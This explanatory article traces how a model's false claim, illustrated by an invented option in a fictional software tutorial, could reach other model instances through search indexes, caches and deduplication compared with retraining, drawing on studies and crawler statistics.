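# How fast model errors spread through search indexes compared with retraining

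## Two ways a model's error can reach other copies

Companies run copies of the same large language model for many people at once, and some of the text those copies write ends up on public web pages. When that text is false, the error can reach other copies by two routes. On the retrieval route, a search engine indexes the page, and another copy finds it as a source when searching for something related. On the training route, a developer collects the page as training material, and a later version of the model learns from it.

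An error usually first reaches another copy sooner through search than through retraining, because running a search takes far less time than building a new model. We can't tell from this how many copies will end up repeating the error, or for how long.

### Weights, instances and versions

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it responds to a given text. Training sets the weights, starting with a long stage called pretraining, in which the developer adjusts them until the model is good at predicting a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is shorter training that adjusts the pretrained model. The term here includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developer then releases the result as a version.

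The developer serves its users by running many copies of a version, called instances, in parallel. All instances of a version share the same weights and differ only in their context, which is the text an instance has to work with at that moment, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents it has opened. When one instance reads a false page, its context changes but the shared weights don't, so no other instance is affected.

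Developers deliberately keep released weights fixed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its documentation that models with the same snapshot date "are identical across all platforms and do not change". But for models before its 4.6 generation, Anthropic also offers short names that point to the most recent dated snapshot. A program that uses a short name can start receiving answers from a newer snapshot, even though its owner has changed nothing and nobody has edited the old snapshot.

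Because its weights are fixed, every version of a model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The cutoff is gradual, so Anthropic lists two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its training data ends in July 2025, but its knowledge is most extensive and reliable through January 2025. The model can get newer information only through its context, which is a large part of why developers connect their models to search.

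### How a page gets into the context

A search engine does most of its work before anyone enters a query. Google's guide for website owners divides the process into three stages. In the crawling stage, automated programs download pages. In the indexing stage, Google analyzes what they downloaded and stores it in the index, a large database. In the third stage, the engine searches the index for pages that match a query and returns those it ranks as most relevant and of the highest quality. Some pages drop out at each stage, and Google doesn't guarantee that it will crawl, index or return any particular page.

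Retrieval, as used here, adds a step in which software puts the search results, or the text of the pages behind them, into an instance's context. The instance can then draw on that text when it writes its answer. Some systems also download a page when the model requests it (a live fetch) instead of relying on a stored copy, but the instance usually still needs an index to find the page.

### An invented option in a tutorial

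Ferrywire is an imaginary software library that programs use to request data from web servers. Its users set options, such as how long to wait for a reply, in a configuration file. A company asks an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, to write a tutorial on dealing with slow servers and post it on the company's blog. The agent writes that setting `retry_ceiling` to 30 will cap the total waiting time at thirty seconds. Ferrywire has no such option, but it ignores settings it doesn't recognise, so the sample code runs without an error and nobody notices the mistake.

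In *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025) had models write the configuration file for password rules on Linux systems, five times for each request. The models invented parameters, and the number varied between attempts. The Linux module that reads the file silently falls back on built-in defaults if the file is misconfigured, so an administrator could believe that a strict rule is in force when it isn't.

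Models also invent names of software packages, a similar error for which there is much better data. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 programming answers from five recent models and checked the packages they named against the live public registries. Depending on the model, between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers named at least one package that did not exist. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the spread of one such name from a single set of model-written instruction files to 237 code repositories, nearly all of them direct copies of the first.

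On the retrieval route, a crawler downloads the tutorial and the search engine adds it to the index. When somebody at another company asks an instance how to limit Ferrywire's waiting time, the instance searches, finds the tutorial and recommends `retry_ceiling`, perhaps with a link to the tutorial as proof. If that person puts the advice into a public help page, two pages now contain the error, and the second can spread it in the same way.

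The second page can repeat the error without endorsing it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles over several rounds from accurate and inaccurate material, without changing their weights. Liu fed the models' earlier articles back to them in one arm and replaced those articles with outside material in the other. By the last round, feeding the articles back had raised the share of new articles that contained the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points and lowered the share that endorsed it by 8.33 points. Every input had six false items and two true ones, so the effect sizes may not carry over to the web. A Ferrywire help page might similarly include the sentence "some guides mention a `retry_ceiling` setting, though the manual does not list it". An instance that retrieves this page would still get the option's name from it.

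The error can also spread through training, starting from the same tutorial. A developer collects web pages to train the next version, and the tutorial passes the filters and becomes a tiny part of the training text. If it has any effect, it shifts the weights slightly, making the model more likely to produce `retry_ceiling` when the subject is Ferrywire and slow servers. An instance of the new version may then recommend the option without searching, so it has no source for the user to check. Fine-tuning can have the same effect if the developer trains on conversations in which an earlier version gave the bad advice. Often, though, one page among billions will presumably not change what the model recommends.

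### Whom each route reaches

Retrieval can spread the error to instances that are already running, even if their version came out years before the tutorial or a different company built the model. This requires a relevant query, a decision to search, and a ranking that brings up the tutorial. An instance that only translates poems never encounters Ferrywire. One that does encounter it carries nothing into the next conversation unless the system saves notes, so the error has to be retrieved again each time.

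Training can't change a running instance, because its weights are frozen. An error learned in training appears in later versions, where every instance has it from the day of release, including those without access to search. Even the instance that translates poems carries the error, but it never shows it because nobody asks about that subject.

A little notation helps to keep these apart. Let a version handle *N* conversations a day, and let a fraction *q* of them turn on Ferrywire's waiting time. Let *r* be the share of those in which the tutorial gets into the context, and *a* the amount by which its presence raises the chance of the false answer. The tutorial then causes about

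*N* × *q* × *r* × *a*

extra false answers a day by retrieval. For a later version that trained on it, the number is about

*N* × *q* × *b*

where *b* is the rise in the chance of the false answer that comes from the altered weights alone. Both expressions contain *q*, so an error about something that nobody asks about does little harm on either route. They differ in what else can move. A change in ranking can take *r* from almost nothing to almost one and back within the life of a version, and deleting the page can bring it to zero. The weights behind *b* stay as they are until the developer replaces the version.

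### The objection that the copies already share the error

If all instances of a version have the same weights, whatever made the agent invent `retry_ceiling` is present in every one of them.

A search index can make a rare error common without any change to the model's weights, because the weights fix only the probabilities of answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In *RAG Collapse* (2026), Druck and Smith asked GPT-5.2 ten times for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, with the same reference pages each time, and received ten different answers. Suppose 3 answers in 100 mention `retry_ceiling`, and one of those three becomes the tutorial. Suppose the tutorial then comes up in 80 of every 100 conversations on the subject, and copies follow it in 70%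 of those. That makes 56 false answers, plus about 0.6 from the 20 conversations in which the tutorial didn't come up, for a total of about 57 in 100.

These figures are invented, and two of them need support. The first is the 3 in 100. Churilov's rates look similar but can't confirm it, because he drew only one answer per model for each of about 40,000 prompts. His data can't distinguish a name that appears in 3% of the answers to one question from a name that appears in every answer to 3% of the questions. If the name appears in every answer, the objection is correct, because the copies already share the error and a page adds almost nothing for that version. Vaidya and colleagues' results varied between runs, which suggests that at least some invented options appear only occasionally.

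The other doubtful figure is the 70%. Shah and Ozgur (2026) provide the best evidence that a single page can have such a large effect, in *Synthetic Web*. They generated small artificial webs, 15,476 articles in all, about invented people and events, and removed every question that GPT-5 could answer without searching. Then they placed one false article at the top of the first page of search results. The true articles stayed available, and the models could search without limit. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 hardly searched more than before (6.6 tool calls per question, up from 6.5). Accuracy among a small group of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%.

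The experiment covers only the top position and only OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. It also covers only subjects on which the models had no prior knowledge, which limits how well it applies to well-known facts much more than to an obscure option in a minor library. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of prior knowledge, using agents that read back their own stored notes on 36 real facts. When all the notes an agent retrieved were false, it copied the falsehood with probability 0.711 for the third of the facts that the models had the least prior knowledge of, and 0.411 for the third they had the most knowledge of, so prior knowledge gave only limited protection. Contradicting documents can also make a model reverse an answer it has already given. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026),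 the small model DeepSeek-R1-8B did so in 67.6% of cases when the documents were separate, and in 76.5% when they were rewordings of a single one.

Rare errors won't necessarily take over. Druck and Smith ran simulations that fed a model's own articles back to it. Some items that had appeared in half of the answers came to appear in all of them, but most rare items vanished. They asked the model for opinions and comparisons, and an invented option may behave differently. Still, an answer that comes up 3 times in 100 needs some luck to be the one somebody publishes.

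The objection also does not account for other models. Spracklen and colleagues, whose study Churilov set out to repeat, tested sixteen models and found that 81% of the distinct invented package names came from only one model. A public page can spread such a name to models that would hardly ever have produced it themselves. This is not true of every name, since Churilov found 104 that all five of his models invented independently.

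### Four meanings of "speed"

With the routes laid out, "how fast does the error spread" turns into four questions with separate answers.

| Quantity | Retrieval route | Training route |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to first exposure | From publication until the tutorial first enters another instance's context | From publication until a version that trained on the tutorial goes into service |
| Cycle time | From the agent's false sentence to the next false answer that the tutorial causes | From the agent's false sentence to the first false answer that the altered weights cause |
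| Number of instances reached | Those that receive a relevant query, search, and get the tutorial | All instances of the new version |
| How long the error lasts | Until the page, its copies and its descendants stop coming up | Until that version goes out of service, and longer if its successor learns the same thing |

Exposure can happen without a cycle finishing. For example, an instance can have the tutorial in its context and still answer correctly because it checked the manual. The distinction matters most for chains. Most answers go to one person in a private conversation, so a further cycle begins only when someone publishes the false answer or a developer collects it. A page can therefore reach its first reader within a day but take months to lead to a second page, or never lead to one.

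The last two decide most of the damage. Suppose the tutorial causes 20 false answers a day through retrieval, and the company takes it down after ten days, with no copies left elsewhere. Retrieval then causes 200 false answers in total. Suppose also that a later version of the model learned the option only weakly and gives 2 false answers a day, but stays in service for a year. Retraining then causes 730 false answers, despite its longer delay and a daily rate one tenth as high. If the tutorial had stayed up for the whole year, retrieval would have caused 7,300.

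## How long crawling and indexing take

Before another instance can retrieve the Ferrywire tutorial, a search engine has to find its address, schedule a visit, download the page, decide to keep it, and add it to the index used to answer queries. Processing a downloaded page used to take days. Since about 2010, Google has probably processed a typical page in less than an hour, and most of the remaining delay is the wait for the crawler to visit.

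### Finding the address

A crawler starts from addresses it already has and adds new ones it finds in links on those pages. A link to the tutorial would normally appear first on the front page of the company's blog, where the crawler can find it on its next visit. If no page links to the tutorial, the crawler can't reach it this way.

Site owners can also give Google the address. They can list it in a sitemap, a file of the site's pages that Google reads regularly, according to *Optimize your crawl budget*, its guide for owners of large sites. For a single page, they can request a visit through Google's URL Inspection tool. Google limits the number of these requests, and repeating one doesn't bring the crawler sooner. Publishing software often submits new pages automatically, so the tutorial's address might reach Google without anyone at the company submitting it.

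With IndexNow, a protocol that Microsoft's Bing supports, a site's software sends the search engine the address of a new or changed page as soon as the page goes up. The search engine then doesn't have to wait for its crawler to find a link to the page, but it may still download the page later or not at all.

### The crawl queue

After the search engine finds an address, some time passes before it visits the page. Google uses the term "crawl budget" for the set of addresses on a site that it can and wants to crawl. The budget depends on how much crawling the site's server can handle and how much Google wants to crawl the site.

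The first part is the crawl capacity limit, which caps the total time the server holds connections open for Google. Every site starts with the same conservative limit. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Its Crawl Budget Doc* (2026) notes that Google added this detail to its guide in July 2026. The limit rises while the server responds quickly and falls when the server slows down or returns errors. Momentic's *Google clarifies its crawl budget guide* quotes a line from the guide saying that all of Google's crawlers share the limit, so visits that check advertisements can leave less capacity for search. Site owners may see a "Hostload exceeded" warning when Googlebot, the crawler for Google Search, has discovered more addresses than it can download.

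How much Googlebot crawls a site depends partly on what Google calls crawl demand. Demand depends on the site's size, how often it changes, and its quality and relevance compared with other sites. Googlebot tends to visit popular pages more often. When demand is low, Google crawls a site less even if the server could handle more.

A company blog with fifty posts will rarely reach the capacity limit, so the tutorial's wait depends mostly on demand. Google wrote its guide mainly for sites with over a million pages, or with over 10,000 pages that change daily. Site owners don't need it if Google crawls their pages the day they're published. Google treats each hostname as a separate site, so a blog with its own hostname doesn't share a crawl budget with the company's main website.

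Some pages wait because the crawler is visiting other pages on the site, such as duplicates or the pages a calendar generates for every future month. It skips others because the site's robots.txt file lists them among the parts of the site that crawlers should avoid. Google can keep a blocked page's address in its queue and download the page once the owner lifts the block.

### How often a crawler returns

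Repeat visits matter even for new pages, because the crawler finds the tutorial by returning to the blog's front page. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999) worked out how fresh a given visiting schedule keeps stored copies. A copy is fresh while it matches the live page, and its average freshness is the share of time that it matches.

They assume that a page changes at random moments, independently of earlier changes, at a constant average rate λ. (Mathematicians call this a Poisson process.) The chance that the page hasn't changed within *t* days of a visit is then e^(−λ*t*). If the crawler returns every *I* days, averaging this chance over the interval gives the average freshness:

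(1 − e^(−λ*I*)) / (λ*I*)

Suppose the company's front page gets a new post every ten days on average (λ = 0.1 per day) and the crawler visits it once a week (*I* = 7 days). Then λ*I* = 0.7, and the average freshness is (1 − 0.497) / 0.7, or about 0.72. The search engine's copy of the page therefore lacks at least one post about 28% of the time.

A new post waits *I*/2 days on average for a visit, which is 3.5 days here, and never more than seven. This is because the visits are evenly spaced and their timing doesn't depend on when posts appear, so a post is equally likely to go up at any point between two visits. If visits come at random times but still once a week on average, the mean wait doubles to seven days, and freshness falls to 0.59 by Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for that case, 1 / (1 + λ*I*).

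Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption that pages change at random by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted distribution. Daily visits can't detect more than one change a day, so the test provides little evidence about pages that change very often, and obscure sites may behave differently. Researchers still rely on the assumption, which *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes as the most standard one in work on crawl scheduling.

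Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that, under their assumptions, visiting pages in proportion to how often they change never keeps a search engine's copies more up to date than visiting every page equally often. Suppose one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the crawler can make only one visit a day between them. A midday visit to the slower page has an even chance of coming after that day's change. If it does, the copy stays correct for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is a quarter of a day. A visit to the faster page, halfway through one of its nine daily intervals, also has an even chance of catching the change, but the copy then stays correct for only 1/18 of a day. The expected gain is 1/36 of a day, one ninth as much.

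If a crawler can make five visits a day to five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, the schedule with the highest average freshness gives the first four pages 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 visits a day and the fastest-changing page none. Cho and Garcia-Molina also applied their method to the change rates they had measured in 1999, assuming an average of one visit per page per month. They estimated that visiting pages in proportion to how often they change would keep 12% of copies fresh, visiting all pages equally often would keep 57%, and the best schedule would keep 62%.

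If the aim is instead to keep the average age of outdated copies low, the page that changes most often of the five gets the most visits, at 1.09 a day. Google's crawl demand depends on popularity as well as staleness, and its guide gives no intervals, so the formula can't predict when Googlebot will return to a particular blog. A schedule that maximises freshness rarely revisits a page that never changes, because the stored copy stays current. If the company later corrects the tutorial, the correction may therefore have to wait for one of those rare visits.

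### Download, rendering and the decision to keep a page

A crawler's visit to a page can fail. Elbeyoglu (2026), in *Monthly AI Crawler Report*, compiled figures from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites. In September 2026, websites answered 38.1% of crawler requests with a 4xx error, which covers refusals and missing pages. Refusals made up 23.8% of all requests. These figures combine all kinds of crawler, and many sites that exclude AI training crawlers let Googlebot in, so Googlebot's failure rate may well be lower.

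Some pages contain little text until their scripts run, so the search engine has to render them, which means running the scripts as a browser would. Rendering takes more computing than reading plain text, and a crawler that skips it may record an almost empty page. Google tells site owners that it might be able to read more of a site if the pages load and render quickly. A tutorial from ordinary blogging software usually arrives as finished text, so rendering should rarely delay it.

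Google then decides whether to index what it has downloaded. According to Search Engine Land's *It can take hours to weeks for new content to be indexed*, it tries to leave out duplicates and URLs that add little value. An original, useful-looking tutorial with one invented option, `retry_ceiling`, can meet these criteria because none of them requires checking that the option exists.

### From batch to incremental indexing

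A page that passed all these steps could once wait days longer for the index to update. Peng and Dabek (2010), who worked at Google, described in *Large-scale Incremental Processing Using Distributed Transactions and Notifications* how the company had removed most of that wait.

In the old system, Google crawled several billion documents a day and ran them, along with the documents it already had, through about 100 processing jobs. All documents had to finish one job before the next could start. Google couldn't process the new documents alone, because they link to old ones and sometimes duplicate them. Each document spent two to three days in this system before it could appear in search results.

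The replacement, Percolator, updates the index one document at a time. When a crawled page arrives, the software looks up and changes only the related entries, such as an existing page with the same content. Each change can trigger the next piece of processing. The median document moved through the new system more than 100 times faster than through the old one. At that rate, a delay of two to three days would shrink to less than 45 minutes.

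Peng and Dabek also ran a narrower test on 240 machines, in which both systems had to match new documents against a collection of a billion to find duplicates. New documents arrived at a rate of 1% of the collection per hour. With the batch method, a document waited about 10 minutes for the previous run to finish and then took 20 minutes to process. Percolator took two seconds on average. When documents arrived at about 40% of the collection per hour, Percolator's queue grew without limit, while the batch method could handle more than 100%. Real search engines crawl a far smaller share of their collection per hour. Google needed roughly twice the computing resources to run Percolator instead of the batch method at the same crawl rate.

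All of these are Google's claims about its own system, and they are sixteen years old, so they don't show how fast its index is today. Processing became 100 times faster, but the average age of documents in search results fell by only about half. Peng and Dabek note that this age includes other delays, such as the time between a change to a page and the next crawl. If Google kept its crawl schedule roughly the same, processing had caused about half of the old delay, and nearly all of the rest came from elsewhere, most likely from waiting for the crawler.

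### Google's current waiting times

In 1999, Cho and Garcia-Molina cited a finding that popular search engines took up to six months to index a new page. Google says on a help page last updated in December 2025 that crawling a new or changed page can take "anywhere from a few days to a few weeks". John Mueller, who handles relations with website owners for Google Search, has said indexing can take "several hours to several weeks", and Search Engine Land reported that it sometimes takes longer. Search Engine Land added that Google can index news sites, including Search Engine Land itself, within minutes.

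These ranges are better read as rough advice to site owners about how long to wait. They can't both be strict limits, because Google has to crawl a page before indexing it, and indexing can't take several hours if crawling always takes at least a few days. Google's crawl budget guide also describes crawling on the day of publication as unremarkable. Neither range comes with a median, so we can't tell from them how long a typical page takes.

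With the weekly visits assumed above, the crawler would take an average of 3.5 days to find the link to the Ferrywire tutorial. It would then have to visit the tutorial itself, and processing would take perhaps another hour. That is consistent with Google's "few days". Google could index the tutorial the same day if it visited the blog every few hours, but it might take weeks or never index it if the blog were new and had no links from elsewhere. If a news site repeated the agent's mistake, its article could become searchable before the crawler had found the tutorial.

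### Crawlers that serve AI search

A chatbot may search its own company's index or use another company's search engine, in which case that engine's delays apply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity each run a crawler for search. OpenAI and Anthropic also run separate crawlers for training data and separate programs for live fetches. Microsoft's Bingbot and Google's Googlebot collect pages for both search and AI training, so the same download can be used for retrieval and training.

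The table gives each program's share of all AI bot requests in January and September 2026. Elbeyoglu compiled the figures from Cloudflare's statistics. Cloudflare counts Googlebot and Bingbot as AI bots because they serve two purposes.

| Company | Search | Training | Live fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OAI-SearchBot: 1.7% → 3.6% | GPTBot: 12.6% → 6.2% | ChatGPT-User: 1.3% → 1.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude-SearchBot: 0.7% → 2.7% | ClaudeBot: 11.8% → 12.0% | Claude-User: no figure |
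| Perplexity | PerplexityBot: 0.2% → 2.2% | no figure | no figure |
| Microsoft | Bingbot: 9.9% → 7.6% | also Bingbot | no figure |
| Google | Googlebot: 38.5% → 24.5% | also Googlebot | no figure |

Crawlers that work only for search made 2.6% of AI-bot requests in January and 10.6% in September. Training crawlers still made 44.0% in September, about four times as many, so a shortage of crawling doesn't explain why the training route is slower. Site owners also exclude training crawlers more often than search crawlers. Of 4,261 robots.txt files that Cloudflare scanned on October 5, 2026, 546 excluded GPTBot from at least part of the site and 279 excluded OAI-SearchBot. If crawlers obey these files, some pages can reach models only through retrieval.

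The level of search crawling is less certain than its recent direction. Cloudflare revised its categories over the summer, which cut the search share for July from 11.6% to 5.6% and moved the difference to training. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), which has figures up to June, describes search-only crawling as "a small and declining share" of crawler activity, but most of the increase in Elbeyoglu's figures came after July.

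A crawler's share can rise while its number of visits falls, so the volumes matter too. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reported that requests from OAI-SearchBot peaked in late October 2025 at about five times their level at the start of the year. PerplexityBot's requests ended the year about 3.5 times higher than they began, and Bingbot's generally rose. Live fetches by all companies together grew more than fifteenfold, but they don't shorten the delay in discovery, because the instance still needs the page's address.

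Even a busy crawler reaches only a small part of the web in a month. Search Engine Journal reported that Cloudflare counted successful downloads for a sample of pages in October and November 2025. Googlebot reached 11.6% of the pages, Bingbot 2.6% and PerplexityBot 0.06%. Among the training crawlers, GPTBot reached 3.6% and ClaudeBot 2.4%. PerplexityBot's figure is probably out of date, given the crawler's growth in 2026. The count excludes pages a crawler downloaded before October and didn't revisit, so the shares don't measure how much of the web each index contains.

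These figures don't give the interval *I* for a particular page, because we don't know how many pages each crawler divides its requests among. Googlebot made about seven times as many requests as OAI-SearchBot in September 2026. If both spread their visits over the same pages in the same way, OAI-SearchBot would visit a front page roughly every seven weeks if Googlebot visited it weekly. A new post would then wait about three and a half weeks on average before OAI-SearchBot found the link, compared with half a week for Googlebot. In practice, a smaller crawler can concentrate on fewer pages and return to them more often. The Ferrywire tutorial might then enter OpenAI's index within days if the blog is among those pages, but otherwise it might never be indexed there.

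## How caches, duplicate removal and ranking delay retrieval

Other instances may not find the Ferrywire tutorial for some time after a search engine indexes it. An instance's search tool may reuse results that it saved before the tutorial existed. The search engine may treat the tutorial as a copy of another page and show only that page. It may also rank the tutorial below the few results that an instance reads. Delays from ranking vary the most. On a crowded subject, ranking can keep a page out of those few results for months or for good, but it causes almost no delay when no other page answers the question.

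### Stored pages and live pages

A cache stores earlier results so that a system can reuse them instead of fetching or computing them again. Search tools can cache page text, the results for a query, or a finished answer. AI companies document how their tools handle page text, and the defaults differ even within one company.

OpenAI's search tool for developers has live access to the web by default. If a developer sets `external_web_access` to false, the tool uses only content that OpenAI has already indexed or cached, according to OpenAI's *Web search*. A separate guide for OpenAI's Agents API, also titled *Web search*, lists three modes: live (the default), cached and disabled.

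Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the opposite default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex normally searches an index that OpenAI maintains and returns stored results instead of fetching pages. It switches to live results if the user gives it full access to the computer. OpenAI chose the stored index to reduce prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions that an agent may follow. A stored copy of the tutorial contains the same mistaken recommendation of `retry_ceiling` as the live page, so the index only delays the spread of honest mistakes like this one.

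A version of Codex from June 2026 added a mode between these two. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Indexed Web Search*, it runs queries live but lets the agent open only addresses that OpenAI's servers have approved. Search results usually come with snippets, short extracts from the pages, which the agent reads even when it can't open the page. Vaughan raises this as a security problem because a snippet can contain a hidden instruction. A snippet that contains "set `retry_ceiling` to 30" is also enough for the agent to repeat the error.

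Some organisations use ChatGPT with offline search, which also retrieves only stored content. In *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, OpenAI doesn't promise when it will refresh any particular address. It warns that a page may be missing if it is new, rarely accessed or "low-signal", and a new tutorial on a small company's blog could be all three. The results may also omit the date OpenAI stored the page, so the user can't always tell how old the copy is.

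Stored content can be recent, though. In *OpenAI is quietly building a hidden cached index for ChatGPT Search*, LLMrefs reports dozens of comparisons between OpenAI's cached and live modes. The cached mode answered correctly about trending stories just hours after they happened. LLMrefs sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers. Its tests concerned subjects of wide interest, so they are little help in estimating how soon OpenAI would store a post about Ferrywire.

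Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to models from several companies, has separate functions for searching the web and reading pages. According to AWS's *Web Search*, Search always uses an index that Amazon builds, and returns titles, URLs and snippets. Fetch, which gets a page's text, checks Amazon's cache first. It goes to the web only if the cache lacks suitable content and the customer has allowed outside access. Codex turns outside access off in every request when it runs on Bedrock.

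If a Bedrock customer leaves outside access switched on but hasn't granted the matching permission, every fetch fails before Amazon's software reads the cache. The model can still answer from the snippets and cite the addresses. A link to the tutorial therefore doesn't prove that the instance opened it, and an instance that saw only the snippet couldn't have noticed anything suspicious in the rest of the page.

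Google's Gemini models have a tool that reads web pages at addresses the user supplies. According to Google's *URL context*, the tool checks an internal index first and downloads the live page only if the index doesn't have it, for example because the page is very new. Google Cloud's *URL context*, the guide for business customers, describes the same two steps and warns that some indexed information may be out of date.

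The fetch tool for Anthropic's Claude models also caches what it downloads. Anthropic says in *Web fetch tool* that the text may not match the latest version of the page and that the cache's behaviour may change over time. It doesn't say how long copies are stored. In versions of the tool from March 2026 onward, developers can control caching with the `use_cache` setting. People who use Claude through its website may not have that choice. In *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a developer writing for Classmethod describes a case in which Claude gave apparently outdated information from a page while ChatGPT gave a newer version. The developer thought the cache was the most likely cause and found no way to bypass it on the website. This is one person's inference from one case, but it fits what Anthropic says about the tool.

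The table compares what happens when an instance has a page's address and tries to read it.

| Tool and setting | Page too new for any store | Page changed since the tool stored it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI search API, live (default) | Tool can read it at once | Tool can read the new version |
| Codex, cached (default) | Unavailable until OpenAI indexes it | Old version |
| ChatGPT offline search | Unavailable until OpenAI indexes it | Old version |
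| Gemini URL context | Tool downloads it at once | Possibly the old version |
| Bedrock Fetch, outside access on and permitted | Tool downloads it at once | Possibly the old version |
| Bedrock Fetch, outside access off | Unavailable until Amazon stores it | Old version |
| Anthropic web fetch, cache on | Tool downloads it at once | Possibly the old version |

Three of the seven settings can read a new page immediately but return an old copy of a page that has changed. Suppose the company publishes the Ferrywire tutorial on Monday, and an hour later a reader pastes its address into a program built on Gemini. Google's index doesn't have the page yet, so the tool downloads it, and the instance reads about `retry_ceiling` on the day of publication. Googlebot indexes the tutorial on Friday, and the company corrects it on Saturday. A reader who pastes the same address on Sunday may still get Friday's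 text, because the tool downloads the live page only when the index has no copy.

This kind of cache lets errors on new pages through at once but delays errors added to old ones. If the agent had added the invented option to a tutorial that Google had indexed months earlier, readers would have kept getting the clean version until the next crawl.

In both cases the reader supplied the address. An instance that starts with only a question has to find the address through an index. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those a user typed or an earlier search returned.

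### Saved results and saved answers

A saved list of search results can delay the retrieval of a new page, although a cache of pages can't delay a page it has never held. If a tool saved its results for "Ferrywire maximum waiting time" this morning and the tutorial entered the index at noon, the tool will leave the tutorial out until it discards the list.

The delay from caching depends on how often people ask. Suppose the tool keeps each list for one day after the query that created it, and people ask this question twice a day on average, at random times. After a list expires, half a day passes on average before somebody asks again, so a saved list exists two thirds of the time. If one exists when the tutorial enters the index, it has half a day left on average. The cache therefore delays retrieval by an average of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of a day, on top of the wait for the next query.

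For a query that arrives μ times a day and a list that lasts *T* days, the average added delay is

(*T*/2) × μ*T* / (1 + μ*T*)

With a hundred queries a day and a list kept for one day, the average delay is almost exactly half a day. With one query every twenty days, it is about 34 minutes, because the tool has nearly always discarded the last list before anyone asks again. Saved results therefore delay errors mainly on popular subjects. If the tool instead refreshes its lists at a fixed time each day, whether or not anyone asks, the average delay is half a day for every subject.

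Some companies that build products on a language model also save whole answers. The simplest answer cache returns a saved answer when somebody sends exactly the same question. A semantic cache also returns saved answers for similar questions. It turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the closest saved question, and returns that question's answer if the two are close enough. It might treat "How do I limit Ferrywire's waiting time?" and "What's the Ferrywire setting for maximum wait?" as the same question. *GPTCache* (Bang, 2023) describes an open-source semantic cache.

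A correct answer in such a cache shields users from the tutorial until the answer expires, but a false one is served even to people whose questions never led to a search. In the invented example from the first section, about 57 of every 100 conversations on the subject ended in the false answer. If a hundred people ask each day and there is no cache, about 57 of them get the false answer daily. With one saved answer a day, all hundred get it on about 57% of days and nobody gets it on the others. The long-run average is the same, but a company that tests its product on a day without the false answer would miss the problem.

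### How a search engine recognises copies

Other sites may republish the tutorial, with or without changes. Search engines look for identical and nearly identical pages to avoid filling the results with copies of the same text. An exact copy is easy to detect, but a copy with a different menu or date at the top takes more work.

Andrei Broder and colleagues developed the classic method in the 1990s for the search engine AltaVista. It breaks each page into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a fixed number of consecutive words. With three-word shingles, the sentence "set `retry_ceiling` to 30 to cap the total waiting time" gives eight, and the first two are "set `retry_ceiling` to" and "`retry_ceiling` to 30".

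The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the number of distinct shingles they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in either page. It ranges from 0 for pages with no shared shingles to 1 for pages with the same shingles. If another site changes "total" to "whole" in the sentence above, three of its eight shingles change. The two versions share five of eleven distinct shingles, so their similarity is 5/11, or about 0.45.

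In a longer text, a single change matters far less. Changing one word in the middle of a 1,000-word page alters 3 of its 998 shingles, assuming no shingle repeats, and leaves the similarity at 995/1001, or about 0.99. Replacing every tenth word changes three of every ten shingles and lowers the similarity to about 0.54. Replacing every fifth word lowers it to 0.25, even though four fifths of the words are unchanged.

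Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, because a billion pages make about 500 million billion pairs. MinHash, also Broder's idea, replaces each page's shingles with a short list of numbers. The software first passes every shingle through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns text into a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number for each page.

The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, which is the fraction of all their distinct shingles that occur on both pages. Because the numbers look random, each of these shingles is equally likely to have the smallest one, and the pages keep the same number exactly when that shingle occurs on both. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each page a list of 100 numbers, and the fraction that match between two pages estimates their similarity.

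Banding then finds likely copies without comparing every pair of lists. The software divides each page's list into *b* bands of *r* numbers, and compares two pages in full only if all the numbers agree in at least one band. (This *r* has nothing to do with the share of conversations in the first section.) For pages with similarity *s*, all the numbers in a given band agree with probability *s*^*r*. The chance that at least one band agrees, and hence that the software compares the pages, is

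1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

With 20 bands of 5 numbers, the chance rises steeply in the middle of the range.

| Change to the page | Similarity | Chance that the software compares the two |
|---|---|---|
| One word in a thousand | 0.99 | Almost 1 |
| Moderate editing | 0.8 | 0.9996 |
| Every tenth word | 0.54 | About 0.6 |
| Heavier rewording | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Every fifth word | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Once two pages are selected for comparison, the software treats them as near-duplicates only if their similarity reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it would keep both pages if every tenth word differed. This method therefore catches copies and light edits, but most reworded versions pass as separate pages.

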